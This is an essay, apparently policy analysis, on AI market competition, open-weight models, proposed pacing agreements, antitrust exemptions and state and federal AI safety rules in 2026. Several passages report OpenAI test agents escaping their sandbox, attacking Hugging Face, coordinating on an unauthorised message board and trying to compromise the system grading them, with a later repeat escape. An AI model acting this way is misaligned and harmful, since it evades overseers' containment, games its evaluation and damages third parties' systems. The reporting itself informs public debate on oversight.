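Abliterated models do pose a danger. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that she thinks their harm outweighs their value to researchers. Closed models have drawbacks too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the platform's staff could not use Anthropic's Claude models to decode the attack because of restrictions on cybersecurity requests. According to The American Conservative, they used GLM, Zhipu's open model, instead.

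Most large developers have publicly supported open weights. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter defending them. It began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and passed 50 within days, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). OpenAI and Google also signed, and Anthropic was the main exception. The signatories asked for targeted measures against the misappropriation of American models, including through distillation (using one model's output to train another), but opposed general restrictions on open models.

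Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said that the people who use the technology should control it, since otherwise it was "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". Cohere released its most powerful model openly in 2026, so this principle suits its business. Nvidia also benefits from open models, because it can sell chips to anyone who wants to run one.

Signing the letter took little effort and did not commit anyone to publish a model. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. Even so, the letter weakens the claim that the largest developers act together against open weights. The comics publishers who wanted to get rid of crime and horror voted while Gaines was in the room, whereas Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, defended products that compete with OpenAI's.

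### New rivals and a four-month gap

Newcomers seem to have gained ground since 2023, which suggests that the commitments did not close the market. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 report by Mozilla, which estimated that leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones and that the gap had narrowed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has long promoted open software and may be inclined to favor open models. But customers can get nearly the same capability for less, which makes it hard to dismiss von Thun's view that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats".

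Much of the competition comes from China. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, all existed before 2025 but became serious rivals to the American companies in 2025 and 2026. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and was still able to publish its model weights, while DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Their rise looks like real entry by the competition agencies' usual test of speed and scale.

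The capability gap is weaker evidence about a small American company, because Chinese developers are largely beyond the reach of any arrangement among American ones, and some have big companies or investors behind them. A developer can also match a rival's capability without winning its customers. Buyers who worry about Chinese suppliers may prefer a closed American model even if it costs more.

The gap may also be narrowing because rivals learn from the leaders' own models. The US government and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. If distillation accounts for much of those companies' progress, restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could widen the gap again by preventing rivals from learning from the restricted models. That would shield the leaders from competition even if they restricted access purely for safety.

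A developer with a four-month lead over open models, which anyone can download, would lose half of that lead by holding a new model back for two months. It would also lose ground to closed rivals. Companies in that position have a reason to want everyone else to slow down too.

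## Joint slowdowns and the request for antitrust protection

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but an agreement to slow down together may be illegal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised both problems on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. An arrangement among competing developers to do this is called a pacing agreement. Amodei also wanted the US government to relax antitrust law for some of the talks between companies, and critics accused him of asking for a legal cartel.

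### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By the summer of 2026 he thought differently. AI was advancing much faster, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

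His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their closed test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the proposal. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

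The attack is well documented, since OpenAI, Hugging Face and the evaluator METR each published an account. The forecast is harder to assess. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and that Amodei does not explain why this incident leads him to forecast a takeover of the internet. Amodei would reply that waiting for better evidence is dangerous. He believes that even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

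Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to cooperate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wanted any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China. He backed limits on exports of advanced chips and measures against distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

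Amodei thought regulation covering every US frontier company would work best, because it would bind companies unwilling to cooperate. Since laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards together, and he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This antitrust exemption would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood the request to cover talks about joint limits on the pace of development, which go well beyond exchanging safety findings.

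### Why a pacing agreement resembles a limit on output

Anthropic had raised the possibility of a joint pause before Amodei's essay. That June, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against one. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts usually condemn deals among competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

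Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit, as the Supreme Court did when engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because many of the people at risk have no dealings with the developers. That was partly true in the engineers' case too, since a badly designed bridge can kill people who never hired its designer. The developers would have to argue that the scale of the danger makes their case different.

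Much depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment:

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
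| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds up another's products |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output |

A pause needs firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties to work, and a plaintiff would use the same things to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

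The broadcasters' cap on advertising minutes shows how a joint limit can raise prices, but a pacing agreement would restrict how quickly models improve rather than how much access to them developers sell. Customers would lose better models, and perhaps some of the price cuts that new models force on older ones. This harm is harder to measure than lost advertising minutes, because nobody can observe a model that was never trained.

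The comparison also changes if rivals outside the agreement can ignore it. A television station that ignored the broadcasters' code could sell more advertising minutes at prices the code had helped to raise. An AI developer outside a pacing agreement could do the members more damage by building a better model and taking their customers. Customers would lose less because they could switch, and the members would soon want to abandon the agreement. Its safety benefit would shrink too, since the outsider might release the kind of model the members were holding back. Whether they cared about safety or profit, members would therefore have a reason to want the agreement imposed on outsiders, and imposing it on smaller rivals could create a barrier to entry.

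### Who would gain from a slowdown

In a hypothetical market, two leading developers are level with each other and six months ahead of everyone else. Customers pay more for a better model, so each leader earns $1 billion a year for every month of that lead. Each spends $4 billion a year developing new models at full speed. A leader working at half speed spends $2 billion a year and makes six months' progress in that time. The table shows a leader's position after one year, including its annual rate of earnings at that point.

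| | Lead over followers | Earnings | Development cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 6 months | $6 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Everyone slows | 6 months | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Only the leaders slow, and followers struggle to advance without them | 5 months | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| The leaders slow and followers catch up | None | None | $2 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

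If everyone slows, the leaders double their profit because they keep their lead at half the cost. Followers save money too, but they can't catch up, and customers wait longer for better models. Critics fear this outcome. But the example leaves out the new customers that better models attract. If slower progress cost a leader more than $2 billion a year in lost growth, the leader would be worse off than if nobody had slowed. That is quite possible in a market growing this fast.

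If only the leaders slow down, they gain as long as they lose less than two months of their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think they might lose less than that. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Followers learn from the leaders' models, copy their proven methods and train on similar data. If American companies held each model back for longer before release, Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay the same or even widen.

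Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would reduce American companies' lead by more, though ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it. These estimates come from one analysis, and Mozilla estimated the gap at only about four months. Delaying releases appears to reduce the lead least, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

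In August, Amodei replied on X to the charge that regulation would entrench companies like his. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unconstrained. He said this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models. In the example, this arrangement would turn a leader's profit into a loss.

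But his September essay says that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if he meant in the essay that leaders would not lose ground to one another, while the August post was about challengers. However, the essay's measures against China would make it harder for Chinese developers, who have been some of the leaders' strongest new competitors, to catch up. American challengers would presumably fare better under the plan.

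Challengers would also need to fall below the threshold at which the rules apply. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is about 1% of the computing used to train today's frontier models and a tenth of the threshold that California and New York use. If the claim is right, a slowdown covering every model above that threshold would bind many of the followers that Amodei says he wants to leave alone. A law could avoid this by setting a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for slowing down.

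### Objections from regulators and rivals

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off all his "alarm bells". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he told an audience at Georgetown University that such companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. An exemption would reduce his agency's authority, but his point about the combination is still a good one, because regulation can keep newcomers out and an exemption can let existing companies compete less.

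Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and has much to lose from rules that favour large closed developers. Gomez therefore has a motive to complain, but an antitrust agency would want to hear from a competitor in his position. Some lawmakers also worried that a waiver could strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

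David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to go ahead and slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He also thought slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face attack, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to expensive lawsuits. Sacks has long opposed Amodei's ideas on regulation, and in August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, responded that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

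Sacks is right that each company can slow its own work without a waiver. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If the two companies really have a duopoly, an agreement between them is the kind of deal that antitrust law treats most severely, and a post from a presidential adviser would not protect them in court.

The Open Markets Institute also opposes the exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". The institute has no AI model to sell, though its mission gives it a reason to distrust any exemption. Hanley and Rao also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime, so they do not oppose all discussion of safety between companies.

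Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned the timing, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can sincerely fear the technology and still profit from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Il Foglio called the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators first and then ask governments to require them of its competitors. That would give Anthropic an advantage only if evaluators burdened its competitors more, and the difference is probably small among companies that already spend billions on computing.

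### Sharing safety information and agreeing on pace

OpenAI stood to benefit from an exemption but saw no need to wait for one. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei that development needed pacing, but said the companies could start giving the public more confidence without an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development, so Lehane's view doesn't settle whether the companies could lawfully agree on the pace of development.

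The current and former antitrust officials whose statements are collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* left the same gap, since none of them said that competitors could agree on when to train or release their models. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left enough room for coordination on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held the same job, said that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so no exemption was needed. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws could already deal with dangerous or defective AI products.

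Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies considered exchanges of technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They did not say the same of exchanges about prices, output or strategic plans. On that reasoning, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how its agents escaped from their test environment. Telling Anthropic when OpenAI's next model would be ready would be much riskier, and agreeing to hold the model back until Anthropic had caught up would be riskier still.

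Under a pacing agreement, each company would want proof that the others had really slowed down. That proof might include training schedules and computing budgets, which competitors should not see. An embedded evaluator could check them and report only whether a company had kept its promise. This would prevent the companies from learning each other's plans, but it would not make the agreement lawful.

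Felstead favours a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defined kind of conduct from prosecution or lawsuits. In March 2026 he argued in Lawfare that Congress could model one on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The antitrust agencies could also announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. His earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even collaboration that clearly does good. This fear is reasonable, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses and state attorneys general are not bound by a federal decision not to prosecute. Encouragement from Woodward therefore offers limited protection. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption and thinks any mechanism must include conditions to stop ordinary collusion.

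The protections under discussion in 2026 would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down. According to Holland & Knight, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, gives only partial protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September.

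In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines for competitors who want to work together. The Justice Department and the FTC took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central. One submission, from the research centre ICLE, proposed a safe zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that share.

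By mid-October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. Developers could also use its business review process, in which a company describes a plan and the department says whether it would challenge the plan. This process suits a narrow project, such as a shared test for biological risks. The department would find it much harder to approve an open-ended promise to slow down, because it would have to predict the effect on competition without knowing how long the slowdown would last.

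### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making paid subscriptions less valuable.

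A slowdown could harm subscribers even if their bills stayed the same. If each month of progress makes a $20 subscription worth $1 a month more to a user, a slowdown that puts progress two months behind leaves that user $2 a month worse off from then on. The plaintiffs would still have to show how much better the models would have been without the slowdown, which is largely guesswork.

They would also have to prove an agreement. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly backed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown. Public endorsements may help prove an agreement, but executives can support the same idea without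 promising each other anything.

The companies had not obviously carried out an agreement either. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of them had named a forthcoming model it would delay or said how long a slowdown would last. The lack of these details helps the companies' legal defence but weakens their claim to be acting urgently.

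The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An objection to the lobbying would have had little chance of success, because the Supreme Court held in the Pennington coal case that competitors do not break antitrust law by lobbying officials together. The July statement may therefore be of little use to the plaintiffs, since it was addressed to the government. A private deal about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

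### Pausing alone

Several developers paused some of their work in 2026 without any agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed its other development. In August it said the pause in training had lasted two weeks. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September and that the company paused training a second time. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

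A pause like this hurts the company that makes it, so it is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing someone else's essay. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to failures in their own systems, and a company may repair a dangerous product out of self-interest. TechRadar noted that both companies also released powerful new models in September.

Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had taken its own first steps towards the rules he wanted for everyone, including delaying pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks. If competitors kept going and the whole delay carried through to release, it would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner, and one reader on X joked that it had simply missed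 its schedule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

Felstead agrees with Anthropic that a pause by one company would achieve little beyond changing who leads. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Each could expect to bear the losses from its own restraint while everyone shared the benefit.

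In his November essay, Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but proposes a law that would slow every frontier company at once. The law would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. Companies would not need an antitrust waiver to comply because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

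## Turning voluntary AI commitments into law

Most AI safety law so far requires things that the leading developers already did by choice, such as writing a safety framework and publishing test results. Critics think such laws favour those developers, because their rivals have to build these practices from scratch.

Suppose two developers are the same size, but only the older one has a safety team, which costs it $5 million a year. If a law then requires every developer to have such a team, the older company pays almost nothing extra and its rival pays $5 million a year. The law may still be fair, since the rival had been saving that money by not having a team. The older company also loses the option of disbanding its team when competition gets harder. It would support this law whether it sincerely wanted every developer to have a safety team or wanted to hurt its rival.

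### Lobbying for a law that hurts competitors

Competitors who force a private rule on outsiders can break antitrust law, as the dress manufacturers did, but they are generally immune if they persuade a legislature to enact the rule. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, decided in 1961, railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking, which included material that seemed to come from independent groups. The Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. It reasoned that a restraint imposed by a government is the government's own act, and that people must be free to tell lawmakers what they want. In Pennington, a 1965 coal industry case, the Court applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials.

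The immunity does not cover sham lobbying, in which a company uses the process itself to harm a rival, for example by filing baseless objections only to delay the rival's licence. It also does not fully cover private standards. The steel interests that packed the vote on plastic conduit claimed immunity because local governments routinely adopted the association's code. The Court rejected the claim in 1988 because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. The steel interests could be liable for any harm the code caused independently of its adoption into law.

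AI developers that agreed on a testing standard and got cloud providers to enforce it would therefore risk an antitrust lawsuit. If they got Congress to enact the same standard, they would avoid that risk, and the standard would bind everyone. Antitrust law thus gives an industry a reason to prefer a statute to private enforcement like the film studios'.

### From company frameworks to statutes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. The legislature noted in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice. It made them compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently. The framework must also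 describe how the company uses "industry-consensus best practices", so practices that the leading developers share may become the standard for everyone else. A company that already issues a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, can put much of the required information there.

However, SB 53 does not require rivals to copy the leaders' safeguards. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A newcomer could satisfy this with a fairly short document.

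The bigger change is that companies must now follow the frameworks they write, which gives every developer a reason to write vaguer limits. A few months before the law took effect, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit in its own framework. A similar release today could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, although xAI would presumably still argue that the limit didn't apply.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The governor scaled it back after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute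 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* from MultiState reports. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept some rules of its own. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and large ones pay a levy that funds the state's oversight. Because only large developers pay it, the levy favors smaller entrants. But a new state office can write further rules, and capture theorists worry about regulators like this one, which depend on the largest developers for money and expertise.

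Illinois went further than either state. Its SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. California's legislators also considered requiring audits, but they delayed the start to 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow, and then dropped the requirement. Because evaluators are scarce, audits are probably the requirement most likely to hurt newcomers.

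The European Union turned company practice into official guidance. Its AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four broad duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance in some other way. Meta, one of the largest companies concerned, refused to sign. CSIS cites an Oxford study that found the code's safety measures overlapped heavily with the companies' own frameworks. But the code also requires outside evaluation, which the industry said went beyond the Act. An exception for models similar to one already considered safe could help developers who trail the leaders, if they can learn enough about the leaders' models to prove the similarity.

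Two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concerned AI evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed both in 2026. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A register helps small developers find auditors. Legal protection for certified models is more worrying because it would make a certificate valuable to customers and investors, much as the Comics Code seal was to wholesalers. A developer that couldn't get a certificate would face higher legal risk for the same product.

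### Which developers the laws cover

The barrier argument depends on smaller rivals having to comply, so the thresholds matter more than the wording of the duties. The table compares five sets of rules, two of which had not become law by mid-2026.

| Rules | Computing power used in training | Money | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations | Training cost of at least $100 million | Lower cut-offs for fine-tuned models |
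| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Short report for smaller developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Academic research exempt |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | None | Over $5 million on the model and over $100 million on all models in a year | None given |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | At least 10^25, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | None | Documentation and copyright duties from 10^23 |

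Under SB 53, a developer above the law's computing threshold but below its revenue threshold has to publish seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Start-ups that only adapt another company's model are normally exempt altogether.

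Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It concluded that the full duties would in practice apply only to those two companies. The count is almost certainly too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. If leading models now take about 10^27 operations, as one critic of Anthropic has implied, then Anthropic and Google are also well over the threshold, and both easily pass the revenue test. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Alibaba also have enough revenue, so each will owe the full duties once it trains a model above the threshold.

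Critics would expect the laws to hurt rivals like Mistral and Cohere. Press reports in early 2026 put Mistral's annualised revenue at about $400 million and Cohere's at about $240 million, so neither would have owed the full duties in California or New York. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to train and probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Michigan's bill seems designed to cover models like R1, but CSIS notes that New York considered and abandoned a similar provision.

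The EU's strictest tier, unlike California's, has no revenue test. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral's Large 2, a 2024 model, exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so a company with a tiny fraction of Google's revenue has much the same duties there as Google. The AI Office can also add a model below the threshold if it poses a comparable risk. The EU's rules therefore deserve closer scrutiny as a barrier to entry than California's.

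### Growing past a cut-off

A revenue threshold creates a jump in costs for a company that crosses it. Suppose the full duties cost $1 million a year, which is more than the estimates of paperwork costs, and a company earns a profit of 10% of revenue. At the threshold of $500 million in revenue, its profit is $50 million. At $505 million it earns $50.5 million but pays $1 million to comply, which leaves $49.5 million, less than if it had not grown. It needs $510 million in revenue to get back to a profit of $50 million.

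That range is too narrow to affect a fast-growing company, which might go from $400 million to $600 million in revenue in a year and raise its profit from $40 million to $59 million. But if audits and strong security made the duties cost $30 million a year, the company would make only $30 million after growing to $600 million, and would do better to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. SB 53 makes the increase in costs easier to handle by using the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a company some warning. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

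If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost about $24 million in four years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would reach much smaller companies. In California, those companies would owe only the light duties until their revenue passed $500 million. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 also sets up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safety and other AI research. If the state funds the cluster, the law could lower one barrier to entry, access to computing, even though its duties add a small one.

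### Who asked for the rules and who fought them

The barrier-to-entry argument about AI took shape in 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models. Tim Wu, a former antitrust official in the Biden administration, wrote in the New York Times that the strictest regulation would leave only companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple, and their closest partners, in the market. He added that it might be no coincidence that these companies had been the strongest advocates of regulation. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, along with Meta, Hugging Face and others, signed a letter objecting to President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Axios, they said its reporting rules could "undermine the next generation of AI innovation".

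Wu's argument was strong against licensing, since a company without a licence cannot sell at all. The investors' complaint was weaker, because no publicly known model had reached the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models, so small companies had nothing to report. Meta's signature also shows that the largest companies did not all want the same thing.

AI companies still disagreed about regulation when states began to write laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53 the next year, but two trade groups opposed it, and three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. According to Government Technology, some of the industry's best-known companies spent millions on a late campaign against SB 53. The legislature responded to the opposition by raising the revenue threshold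 from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the attorney general's power to change who the bill covered.

Companies trying to burden their smaller rivals would be unlikely to campaign for a higher revenue threshold, which exempted developers with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue. The changes suggest the largest developers mostly wanted lighter duties for themselves. Anthropic's support fits the barrier argument better, because the company already published a framework and the law added little to its burden, but it also fits a sincere belief in such frameworks.

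Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* argues that AI safety rules run a serious risk of capture. The R Street Institute cites a study that attributes this risk to public alarm about AI and to lawmakers' reliance on developers, who know their own systems better. R Street adds that large companies have paid the fixed cost of organising politically, whereas people who have not yet started a company have no lobbyist. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that a market with few companies is easier to capture, and that regulators tend to treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which favours existing products. Yet he counts SB 53 among the measures that help customers compare the safety of models, and considers CalCompute a good way to help newcomers.

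Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Interviews don't measure how often this happens, but the history of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits the experts' fear better than Wu's. Like a weak industry code, a weak law can still serve incumbents if it persuades the public that the problem is under control.

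### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The accord asks developers of frontier models for four measures:

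1. Controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

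The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law over time. AI Central sees this possibility as the accord's real value to the companies. It argues that they would already have written the rules and shown that they complied, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build the whole compliance structure from scratch.

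The argument has some force because press and legal summaries of the accord mention no revenue or computing threshold. If Congress copied the four measures into law without one, a company with 30 employees would need an internal checking team, an outside auditor and independent directors. Its cheapest option might be to avoid building frontier models. If Congress added California's thresholds, the measures would mostly apply to the companies that signed the accord.

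AI Central probably exaggerates when it claims that every signatory already has all four layers, and it offers no company-by-company evidence. It also points out that the accord's commitments fall short of what the companies had publicly demanded that month, and that the accord has no deadlines or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. These terms would not be enough for an incumbent that wanted to shut out rivals.

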